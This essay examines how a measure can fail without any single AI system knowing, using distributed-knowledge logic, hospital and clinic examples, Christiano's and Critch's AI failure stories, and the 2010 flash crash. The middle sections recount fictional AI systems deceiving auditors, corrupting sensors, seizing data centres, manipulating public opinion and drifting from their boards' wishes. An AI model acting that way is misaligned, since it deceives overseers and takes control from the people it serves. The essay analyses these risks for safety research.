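# When a measure stops tracking reality and no single AI system knows it

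## What it means for a measure to fail without any system knowing

A measure fails when it keeps improving while the thing people use it to track gets worse. Institutions still depend on measures because the outcomes they exist to produce are often slow, costly or hard to observe. As AI systems take over more of the work of firms, markets and public agencies, researchers have begun to ask whether people or the systems themselves would notice such a failure. It may be that no single person or program would, because each has only some of the facts that show the failure and nobody has put them together.

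A hospital waiting list is an everyday example. The target, meaning the outcome people care about, is that everyone who needs an operation gets one. This is hard to judge, so managers count the names on the list. That count is the proxy, the measured quantity that stands in for the target. A clerk can lower it by booking more operations or by removing everyone who failed to answer a letter. The gap is the difference between the progress the proxy indicates and the actual progress toward the target, and it is wide after a round of removals.

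Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when proxies become harmful. It uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which several features of the world matter, the proxy counts only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because anything still spent on an uncounted feature could go to a counted one. Suppose happiness x and beauty y both matter, true value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising x leads to roughly x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a clear loss if the starting point was x = y = 3, which is worth 6, but a small gain if it was x = y = 2, which is worth 4. A poor starting position can therefore make a bad proxy look like a good one.

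Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden takeover. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano connected it to failing proxies under the heading "You get what you measure". Trial and error works for goals that give quick, measurable feedback, such as reducing reported crimes. It works badly for preventing crime, which requires people to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. In his account, police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures, and companies eventually raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) developed this worry at length.

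In Christiano's story, people recognise bad proxies, at least early on, and respond by improving them and adding restrictions. As the system grows more complex, these repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so they too are made by trial and error, with their own easily measured objective. Much of the public vaguely senses that something is wrong, but educated opinion stays divided, partly because people do get richer for a while. Christiano concludes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure.

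A critic on LessWrong, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, objects that history offers a more reassuring precedent. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for solving optimisation problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The story is a fair warning against assuming that people will always follow a bad proxy. But Dantzig was going to eat the meals himself and could easily tell that the diets were bad. Ben Pace (2020), in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, describes the opposite situation, in which crime, income and health figures all look excellent and people have lost any independent way to check them.

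Opinions differ on whether AI systems could detect a failed measure when people no longer can. The pessimistic argument is that a gap between the measure and reality can arise from the interaction of many systems, people and markets, each working on its own task with its own data. No single model then has the information that would show the measure has failed, so a developer could examine every model separately and still miss the failure.

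The reply is that capable models working inside institutions read widely and predict well. A failing measure leaves traces in complaints, accounts and correspondence. A model that predicts these records accurately would contain information about the gap between the measure and reality, even if no one asked for it.

Christiano's remarks partly support each side. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that videos of the world might still look fine after things had gone wrong, and that the facts needed to see the deep problem would be too complicated for humans to understand. He also expected that a weaker AI could recognise hints along most routes to corrupted sensors, though he thought this safeguard would eventually fail.

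### Distributed knowledge

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with who knows what, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if a person who knew everything its members know would know that fact, even if no member does. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) introduced the term for networks of computers. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995), gives an example in its opening chapter. Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol. Together they have enough information to conclude that Bob loves Susan, though neither knows it alone.

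The formal definition uses possible worlds, where a world is one complete way things might be. Write Wᵢ for the set of worlds that agent i cannot rule out on its own information. For a group G with members 1 to n, and a fact φ:

- Agent i knows φ, written Kᵢφ, when φ is true in every world in Wᵢ.
- The group has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, when φ is true in every world in W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ.

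The intersection contains only the worlds that no member can exclude, so a world that one member can exclude is excluded for the group.

Suppose three programs run the hospital's waiting list, and each operation takes one person off it. Program A keeps the count, which fell by 400 this month. Program B logs referrals and recorded 900 new patients. Program C logs operations and recorded 600. The list should have grown by 300, but it shrank by 400, so 700 people left it without an operation.

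No single program or pair of programs has enough information to draw that conclusion. The data from A and B show that 1,300 people left the list, but all of them might have had operations. The data from A and C show that the list shrank by 400 after 600 operations, which is what an accurate list would show if 200 people had joined. The data from B and C imply that the list should have grown by 300, but neither program has the list's actual length to check this against. An engineer could read the entire memory of any two of these programs and find no sign of the missing patients.

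Computer engineers have long dealt with this kind of failure. In a deadlock, programs on a network wait for one another in a circle, so none can proceed, and each has information only about its own place in the queue. Halpern and Moses describe the network as having distributed knowledge of the deadlock at first. A detection algorithm then gathers the pieces until at least one program knows, a step they call fact discovery. They also identify a case where there is nothing to discover. If all the processors work from one common memory, and their knowledge depends on its contents, then each processor already knows everything the group knows collectively. The reply about capable models relies on something close to that condition, namely that each model has read most of what the others have read.

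How the members of a group combine their information also affects what they know together. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions of the term and notes that logicians have never settled on one. In some definitions, the members exchange statements. In the most common one, given above, they merge their information directly, as if joining databases or neural networks. Merging yields at least as much knowledge as exchanging statements, and sometimes more, because a member may be able to tell two possible worlds apart without being able to express the difference in the group's shared language. The hospital's three figures are easy to put into words, but a neural network's grounds for suspicion may not be, in which case written reports could leave out something the merged data would show.

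*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that a group can have distributed knowledge of something its members could not all learn by talking, though the term is commonly misread as whatever they would know after talking. The three programs can have distributed knowledge that "patients have gone missing and program A does not know it". Program A can never come to know this, because once it learns that patients have gone missing, the second half is false. An outsider with access to everyone's information, such as an auditor, is best placed to know it. Anyone investigating a past failure faces the same difficulty. The investigation spreads the knowledge, so what people can see afterwards is poor evidence of what any of them could see before.

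### What a system represents and what it could work out

Under the logical definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, however long the reasoning would take. Fagin and colleagues call such agents logically omniscient, and note that a child who was not particularly bright could have all the information needed to solve a puzzle and still not solve it. In their account, an observer ascribes knowledge to the agent, even if the agent is a wire in a computer, and the agent need not be able to answer questions using that knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention a stricter reading, on which a processor knows a fact only if it is stored explicitly in a designated part of the processor's memory.

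In what follows, a language model knows a fact if it represents it, meaning that it carries the information in a form that affects its behaviour or that an observer can read out. The model may never state the fact, and nobody may be able to find it as a sentence in the model's memory. This definition lies between the two readings above, neither of which quite fits language models.

Suppose one model receives all three hospital figures in a long report and someone asks it to draft a press release. It may never do the subtraction. Researchers who examined its activations and weights might find the three numbers but no conclusion. If someone then asked how many people left the list untreated, the model would probably answer quickly. It could have worked out the gap all along, but it represented the gap only once someone asked. A correct answer to a question therefore does not establish that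 the answer was influencing anything before the question was asked.

### Four states of knowledge

With "part" meaning any one model, program, person or firm within the larger system, a gap can be in one of four states.

| State | Who knows of the gap | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | Some part knows and reports it | Asking, or reading the reports |
| 2. Unstated | Some part knows and does not report it | Reading that part's internals, or questioning it if it answers honestly |
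| 3. Distributed only | No part knows, but the gap follows from their combined information | Pooling the information |
| 4. Not derivable | No part knows, and all the information together leaves the matter open | Taking a new measurement |

Dantzig's vinegar was a stated gap because he saw the problem and said so. The hospital's gap would be unstated if a clerk had struck off the 700 patients and kept quiet, and a frank interview could bring it out. (Reading a model's internals might reveal such a gap, but a person has to be questioned.) The hospital case as described has three programs and no clerk, so its gap is distributed only. The model drafting the press release is also a distributed case, although all the pieces are in one place and a single question is enough to combine them.

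The fourth state appears when someone asks what happened to the 700 people who left the list. Some may have recovered, some may have paid for private care, and some may have died. If the hospital keeps no record of people after they leave the list, the pooled data show how many left but nothing about their health, so someone has to telephone them to find out.

These states fit Halpern and Moses's ranking, in which "someone knows" is stronger than "the group has distributed knowledge", which is stronger than "it is true". Stated and unstated gaps both meet the strongest condition, since in each case someone knows. The logic doesn't distinguish between knowledge that is shared and knowledge that is kept private, but the difference matters a lot for oversight because it determines whether asking is enough. Mistaking one state for another also wastes effort. If knowledge of the gap is only distributed,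 an inspector who reads every model's internals will find nothing and may report that all is well.

### When each system has only weak evidence

The hospital figures prove their conclusion, but real evidence usually only makes a conclusion more or less likely. Such evidence can be spread across systems, just as facts can.

Suppose the prior probability that a gap exists is 1%. Ten systems each come across one piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the gap is real as if it is not, and the pieces are independent, so that once the truth about the gap is fixed, one tells nothing further about another. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each piece of evidence doubles the first number. After n independent pieces the probability of a gap is

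2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99).

For one system, n is 1 and the result is 2/101, or about 2%. For the pool, n is 10 and the result is 1,024/1,123, or about 91%. An alarm set at 50% would go off for the pool but not for any of the ten systems.

However, pooling works only if the systems share the right information. If each shares only its verdict, the tally is ten to zero against a gap. If each shares its probability and someone takes the average, the answer is 2%. Only a reader who sees the evidence, or who knows that each system started at 1% and moved to 2%, can multiply the pieces together and reach 91%. If some of the ten had looked for such evidence and found none, the probability would be lower.

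The independence of the evidence matters even more. If the systems read the same news reports or buy data from the same supplier, their ten pieces of evidence may be worth only five independent ones. The pooled probability is then 32/131, or about 24%, and passing 50% takes seven independent pieces. This complicates the reply about widely read models, because shared reading gives each model more of the evidence but also means that agreement among ten of them may count for little more than the opinion of one.

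For each case that follows, we need to establish which of the four states the gap was in while the proxy still looked healthy, and whether thoroughly examining any one part would have revealed the gap.

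## The Production Web story and what its machines would know

The Production Web is a fictional economy of automated companies that supplies people with cheap goods while using up the land, water and air they need to live. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described it on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems rather than one dominant system.) In the story, humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause, so it is a natural test of the claim that a measure could fail without any one system knowing.

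### How the web grows

The story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows, communications and interpersonal dynamics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly, and they automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive.

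Heavily automated firms make deals faster and more inventively than others, and they form a small economy, trading materials, property, construction and utilities among themselves. Once robotic manufacturers join, the group can keep running without input from outside companies. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail.

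All this time, people receive abundant goods and services at very low prices. That abundance is the proxy in the story, and the target is people's long-term well-being and survival. Consumer welfare is the standard in antitrust policy, so nobody can make a case against firms that sell so much so cheaply. By the time people agree that abundance no longer tracks their long-term well-being, the firms' facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The firms no longer need to appease anybody, and they keep depleting farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

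Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. Critch calls what the versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the rest keep going and that walker catches up. People swap places at the front, and whoever is there does most of the navigating.

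Critch suggests looking for the control loop that keeps such a process on course. In the Production Web, that loop is competitive pressure to produce, which replaces slower producers with faster ones whatever order the jobs disappear in. Correcting or shutting down one company may therefore achieve little, because a competitor takes over its part. Critch still thinks it would help to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. He thinks reducing the competitive pressure would help too, and that we arguably need both.

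However, a robust process can continue even when all its participants know where it is heading, as everyone walking to the restaurant does. The Production Web could keep growing because nobody notices the harm, or because everybody notices but no firm can afford to stop. Better information would help only in the first case.

### What the machines might know

In Critch's story, regulators struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, and worried board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Critch writes almost nothing about what the machines know. He describes the companies' true objectives as large and opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days of the software boom. This description covers how little people can read in the networks, but not what information the networks contain.

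The machines in the Production Web story might contain much of the relevant information. The management software has access to a firm's communications as well as its accounts. A company that buys water has to forecast its price, and an accurate forecast would carry information about how fast the supply is shrinking. To represent the gap between the measure and reality, the software would also have to connect the shrinking supply with people's survival, and its work may never require it to.

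Critch's fastest version of the story shows more of what the machines would know. The companies are "decentralized autonomous organizations", programs that broker deals by email and take a cut in a digital currency. By day 90 many of them can model human institutions extremely reliably and do "detective work" to infer private information. They run anonymous news sites and select articles that keep the public's view of them positive. They also give homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes houses to deter them from supporting regulation. A program probably could not choose such gifts well without forecasting what people would otherwise object to. In this version some machines probably represent at least part of the gap without reporting it, so a thorough examination of the right one could reveal it.

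The slow version could have any of the four kinds of gap. The same competitive process drives both versions, so we cannot tell from the process alone who knows about the harm.

### Sensors that only ever report good news

A week after Critch's post, Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had drafted some months earlier. "Outer" means that the machines pursue the kind of result people trained them to produce, and the fault lies in what people rewarded. Christiano presents the story as a bad case rather than a forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and things still turn out worse.

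In his story, machines come to run factories, investments and defence, and people can soon judge them only by results. In one early scandal, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a third, drones defending a city in a war game let the enemy take it, as long as the enemy corrupts the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

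People respond sensibly by penalising systems when a fraud comes to light later, replacing false audit figures with corrected ones, and adding satellites, cameras and auditors to check the other auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year. For a long time this works, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But machines now build and maintain the sensors too, and people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another machine. Eventually machines plant security flaws in some sensors, destroy others, seize the data centres and replace the training records with images of good news, so the reports look perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

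Some of these machines could hardly do their part without representing the gap between the measure and reality. A machine that plants a flaw in a camera to keep it showing a safe street needs information about both what will happen in the street and what the camera will show. This assumes that the machine picks the flaw by forecasting its effects, as Christiano intends. A machine that found the flaw by chance during training, and repeated it because the reward was high, might have no such information.

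Other machines in the story could work without representing the actual state of the world. Christiano describes watchdog systems that people train to find frightening problems, and these always find some, whether or not there is anything to fear. He also describes sceptical auditors that always report a problem they cannot demonstrate. Warnings that are equally frequent whether or not anything is wrong provide no evidence, so neither system needs to track what is happening to produce them. The same may be true of a system that only predicts sensor readings. If the readings will be good whatever happens, it can predict them perfectly without modelling what happens. This is a weakness in the argument that models which predict well would represent the gap between the measure and reality, because good prediction requires that only while the records still depend on the truth.

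In the comments under the story, a reader asked Christiano which machines were misaligned. He answered that every one was, because each searches for plans whose outcomes people will judge good in hindsight, whether or not people actually get what they want. He added that the story was not about helpful machines frustrated by "emergent properties of their interaction". He calls them misaligned because they take actions that they can easily tell their operators would not want. For example, the system preparing the Ponzi scheme's accounts compares many possible reports and selects those that deceive the auditor, although it can predict that the client will eventually object.

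In Christiano's story, the gap between the measure and reality is therefore mostly unstated. Researchers who could read the internals of the systems building the sensors would have a good chance of finding it. The two stories look alike from the outside, but only Critch's allows for a failure that researchers would miss even if they inspected every machine.

### Would an aligned machine have warned the board?

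The comments under Critch's post focused on his assumptions about individual systems. He expected companies to make good progress on single-single alignment (getting one AI system to do what one person or organisation wants) because they have strong commercial reasons to. Christiano could not see how the story would happen if they succeeded. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and discuss the situation openly.

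Critch replied that the board would already have told the automated chief executive to stop checking in. At first the software meets the board regularly and takes its guidance, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The software might warn that its decisions will drift further from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, since a number close to 1 is not 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

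If the software warns the board, as in this reply, the warning describes the gap between the measure and reality, at least in outline. Nobody would have to pool evidence to find it, and the failure is one of bargaining between companies.

Christiano disagreed that such a system was nearly aligned. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" to keep a board locally happy while drifting further and further from what the board really wants, or to behave well only when someone can check while understanding that one's actions will lead to that person's death. Another commenter attributed the disagreement to how much effort check-ins take. The system looks only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if each one takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system.

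Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from AI, looked at governments instead of companies. If alignment works well enough that an AI adviser will not blatantly lie about a coming extermination, he argued, then such advisers will tell the major powers what is at stake, including the deaths of their own leaders. He pointed out that a few countries hold most of the power to respond. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then had a combined economy of over $40 trillion and China one of over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He thought this made a bargain feasible. He allowed that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more. (A similar dispute over AI advisers resumed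 in 2025.)

A third commenter tried to construct a disaster in which nobody lies or knowingly gambles. The scenario adapts another of Critch's stories, in which two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically and a false alarm starts a war. In the new version, leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are not very good at strategy. The systems openly recommend hair-trigger threats and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best policy. When something sets off the threats, the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

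Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand irreversible control to such incompetent systems. He replied that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be awful at forecasting the risk, and that the outcome should not be a great surprise on average because the AI's forecasts would be calibrated. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who see a system outperform them in many fields may wrongly assume that it does so in this one, and people have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

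Calibration is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A forecaster is calibrated if about 2% of the events it rates at 2% happen. In the earlier example, ten systems with one weak clue each can all be perfectly calibrated at about 2%, even though their pooled clues would justify about 91%. Shulman's argument still holds for nuclear war, because even a 2% chance is ample reason to warn a president. It is less convincing for a slow decline hidden by a healthy-looking statistic, where an official could receive a hundred 2% warnings and reasonably ignore them all.

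### Whether anyone claims that no AI would know

Christiano came closest to the pessimistic argument when he granted in passing that the dynamic in Critch's story might be invisible to the aligned AI systems taking part in it as well as to people. But he found it hard to say why without understanding the dynamic. Critch answered by pointing to competition and failed bargaining, neither of which would prevent the AI systems from seeing what was happening.

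Later works make related claims, but they don't address what a single AI system can know. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals. That claim concerns what the systems pursue, and a system that faithfully follows its instructions can still represent the damage they cause. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of agents that settle into collective states contrary to the system's goals, a failure "invisible to component-level evaluation". A tester can't detect this failure by examining one agent in isolation, but the same agent might represent it once back in the group. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that governing interacting agents takes information about the whole ecosystem that "no single actor can obtain on its own".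 That argument concerns how the EU's AI Act divides duties among companies, and it leaves open what any one model might work out.

None of these works, and no one in the 2021 exchange, states outright that no single AI would know the measure had stopped tracking reality. The pessimistic argument therefore still needs an example in which every system does its job honestly and none of them has that information, though a small one is easy to build.

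### Five clinics and a hundred missing patients

In a hypothetical example, five clinics are arranged in a circle, each with 100 patients waiting and its own AI scheduler. Patients join a clinic's list when they register there and leave it when they are treated or referred elsewhere. This week each scheduler refers 20 patients to the next clinic, and none of those patients has registered there yet when the clinics publish their figures.

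| | Actually waiting | In transit | On the published lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per clinic | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All five | 500 | 100 | 400 |

The published total has fallen by a fifth, but nobody has received any treatment. Every count is accurate under its own rule, and no scheduler has hidden anything or disobeyed an instruction.

The first clinic's scheduler has a list of 80 and a log of 20 referrals. It has a record that those 20 still need treatment, but not of how the second clinic counts them. If the second clinic lists patients as soon as someone refers them, and the other clinics have referred nobody, the lists miss no one. The scheduler's own records can't rule that out. An engineer who examined all its internals would find the numbers 80 and 20 and a correctly applied rule.

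The gap is therefore only distributed knowledge. Two neighbouring clinics could discover part of it by comparing their lists, since 20 people would be on neither. Finding all 100 people requires the records of all five clinics.

Whether anyone puts those records together depends on who runs the clinics. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, separates systems that one organisation governs from systems that several organisations run under agreed rules. A single health authority running all five clinics could add up the referral logs in an afternoon. Five independent clinics would need a rule requiring them to share the logs, and someone would have to think to propose it. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that "no single organisation's controls can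 reach".

The schedulers' ignorance may not last. Suppose the referred patients register a week later and each clinic promptly refers another 20. Every list rises to 100 and falls back to 80 before the next count, so the published total stays at 400. But the first clinic has now registered 20 people whose referral letters are a week old. If its scheduler compared the dates and knew when the sending clinic had removed these patients, it could tell that they had spent a week on no list. The reply about capable models depends on this kind of trace, which appears here after a single cycle.

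### What a scheduler could infer from its copies

A scheduler might not have to wait for the letters. Critch's companies use software "based on variants of the algorithm", and real organisations often buy the same model from the same supplier. If the first clinic's scheduler knows that the other four clinics run the same model under the same rules, it can treat its own behaviour as evidence about theirs:

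1. The second clinic counts patients as I do, so it will not list my 20 until they register. At least 20 people are missing.
2. If the other clinics also had 100 patients waiting, their schedulers made the same decision I did and referred 20 each.
3. The lists therefore show 5 × 80 = 400 people, another 5 × 20 = 100 are in transit, and 500 are waiting.

No clinic has sent any data, but one scheduler can now work out a gap that seemed to need five sets of records, because it knows that the others run the same model. This is a serious difficulty for the pessimistic argument, since an economy run by a few widely used models would give each copy a great deal of information about what the others are doing.

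The inference is reliable only if the assumption in the second step holds. Suppose the shared rule is to refer everyone above a list of 80, and the clinics actually have 100, 90, 85, 80 and 70 patients. They refer 20, 10, 5, 0 and 0, so 35 people are in transit. The first scheduler, reasoning from its own 20 referrals, would estimate 100. The published lists would not fully correct this estimate, because under this rule a clinic with 80 patients and a clinic with 180 both report 80. A scheduler that shares a model with the others can know how they would respond to a given situation, but it still has to find out what situation they are in. The first step requires only a common counting rule, so a scheduler could be sure that a gap exists while being badly wrong about its size.

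The inference would be even weaker in the Production Web, because competing suppliers sell different variants of the software, each company's network has its own tuning, and the companies do different kinds of work.

Whether a system could make such inferences also affects who is to blame. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. It counts a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if the system could in principle have predicted that reason. Harm that depends on context nobody gave the system is a mistake, as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user it doesn't know is at a funeral. The missing patients look like this kind of mistake until the scheduler learns that its neighbours run the same model. From then on it could predict the missing patients,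 so the failure begins to meet the definition of misalignment.

But like the model drafting the hospital's press release, the scheduler may never make the inference, because nobody has asked it how many people are waiting across the region. Working alongside other systems may also make it less likely to check. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), single agents building a news recommender combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while teams of agents built one with no explicit safeguards in 37 of 50. The paper suggests that a reviewer's presence may suppress the scrutiny an agent would otherwise apply to its own work, because each agent assumes that alignment is someone else's responsibility. A scheduler that treats the regional total as the health authority's responsibility would similarly be less likely to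 check it.

Identical copies also tend to overlook the same things. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of considering patients in transit. If five different models run the clinics and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one considers them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If five copies of one model all respond alike, the probability stays at 30%. Using different models would make it harder for any scheduler to predict the rest, but more likely that at least one warns of the problem.

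## Trading volume as a false sign of liquidity in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in about four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of the loss over the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. During the fall, a program selling for a large investment firm set its pace by trading volume, which kept rising as buyers disappeared. Unlike the hypothetical example of the five clinics, this failure happened, and researchers later obtained a record of every trade in the market where it began.

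### Why traders judge liquidity by volume

A market is liquid if people can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Nobody can observe liquidity directly, because it depends on how others would respond to an order not yet placed. Trading volume, the number of shares or contracts traded in a given period, is easy to count, and exchanges publish it continuously. Traders often use volume as a proxy for liquidity because heavy trading suggests that there are plenty of willing buyers and sellers.

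Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. It rises by ten whether ten investors each buy a contract to keep or traders pass a single contract along ten times, but in the second case the market has absorbed only a tenth as much selling. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the finance professor Timothy Johnson tested the belief that volume and liquidity go together, using government bond trades from the mid-1990s and stock market reports going back to 1927, and his findings contradicted it.

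### How the selling program worked

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors can sell E-minis to help offset losses on shares they own, since sellers gain if the index falls. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

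At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed, which the report calls only a "large fundamental trader", began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule keeps a seller small relative to the market as long as volume tracks the number of willing buyers. The whole order sold in about 20 minutes. In a similar sale during the previous year, the firm's first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, using manual trading and several programs that also accounted for price and time.

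Some of the buyers were investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market. The rest included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. They soon began reselling the contracts. With too few other buyers, they traded rapidly with one another, which the report calls "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

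A contract can pass between traders many times before anyone buys it to keep. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, compared this to a tennis ball crossing the net many times before a player wins the point, in remarks that the brokerage Themis Trading quoted on its blog.

By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

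Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting company Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

### How selling and volume fed each other

The program's sales added to volume, and so did every resale by the high-frequency traders. Because the program sold a fixed share of volume, the added volume made it sell faster. Four days after the crash, CME Group, which runs the exchange, published five-minute volume figures in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). They show how much the rule let the program speed up its selling.

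| New York time | E-minis traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | about 6,600 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | about 14,600 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | about 22,300 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | about 24,800 |

A simple model shows when this loop becomes dangerous. Suppose other people trade B contracts a minute regardless of the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If Vₜ is the volume in minute t, then

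Vₜ₊₁ = B + 0.09k Vₜ.

If every buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and volume settles at B/0.91, about 10% above B. If k is 5, it settles at B/0.55, about 82% above B. If k is 12, 0.09k is 1.08, so volume grows every minute without limit and the selling grows with it. The formula doesn't include price, so a falling price doesn't slow the program.

Nobody has measured k for that afternoon, and volume also rose for other reasons, including alarm about the Greek debt crisis. The table therefore shows how the program's pace responded to volume, but not how much of that volume the program caused.

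### What each participant could see

| Participant | Information during the crash | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selling program | Its own order and the past minute's volume | Whether the buyers meant to keep the contracts |
| High-frequency trader | Its own holdings, public trades, and public orders up to ten price steps either side of the last trade | Who was trading, and how much the large seller had left |
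| Exchange | Every E-mini order and trade, with the account behind it | How much the seller had yet to submit, and who was trading in the stock market |
| Regulators | Public data | An account-by-account picture of who was buying and selling |

The fall and recovery took 36 minutes, but reconstructing them took far longer. In a joint statement, SEC chair Schapiro and CFTC chair Gensler (2010) noted that their staffs had released preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. The full report followed on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

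*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives the most detailed description of who traded with whom, and their early analysis also informed the regulators' report. They could see which accounts were behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, over 15,000 accounts in all. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders.

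These 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with the slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000. While the price was falling, long-term investors as a group sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. The two groups of intermediaries together could therefore have held less than a fifth of that excess, and arbitrageurs and other short-term traders took most of it.

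Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash. On the three earlier days, their holdings had moved with prices in a regular pattern from second to second, and the pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. An inspector who compared their trading that afternoon with their trading earlier in the week would have found little wrong, though the test covers the group as a whole and could have missed a change in one account. Their usual behaviour could still do harm during a crash. *The Flash Crash* (2011), an earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse.

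### Disputes over the large order

On the day the regulators' report came out, CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the seller had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and had done more than half of its selling while prices were recovering. In *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, FOW reported a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, which argued that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

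The exchange's percentages are compatible with the regulators' figures, but they measure the order against gross volume, which hot potato trading had inflated. The program's sales during the fall, about 35,000 contracts, roughly equaled the entire excess of long-term selling over long-term buying. That makes the order look far more important than a 5% share suggests. It doesn't prove the order caused the crash, because many other investors were selling too, and some might have sold more if Waddell & Reed had sold less.

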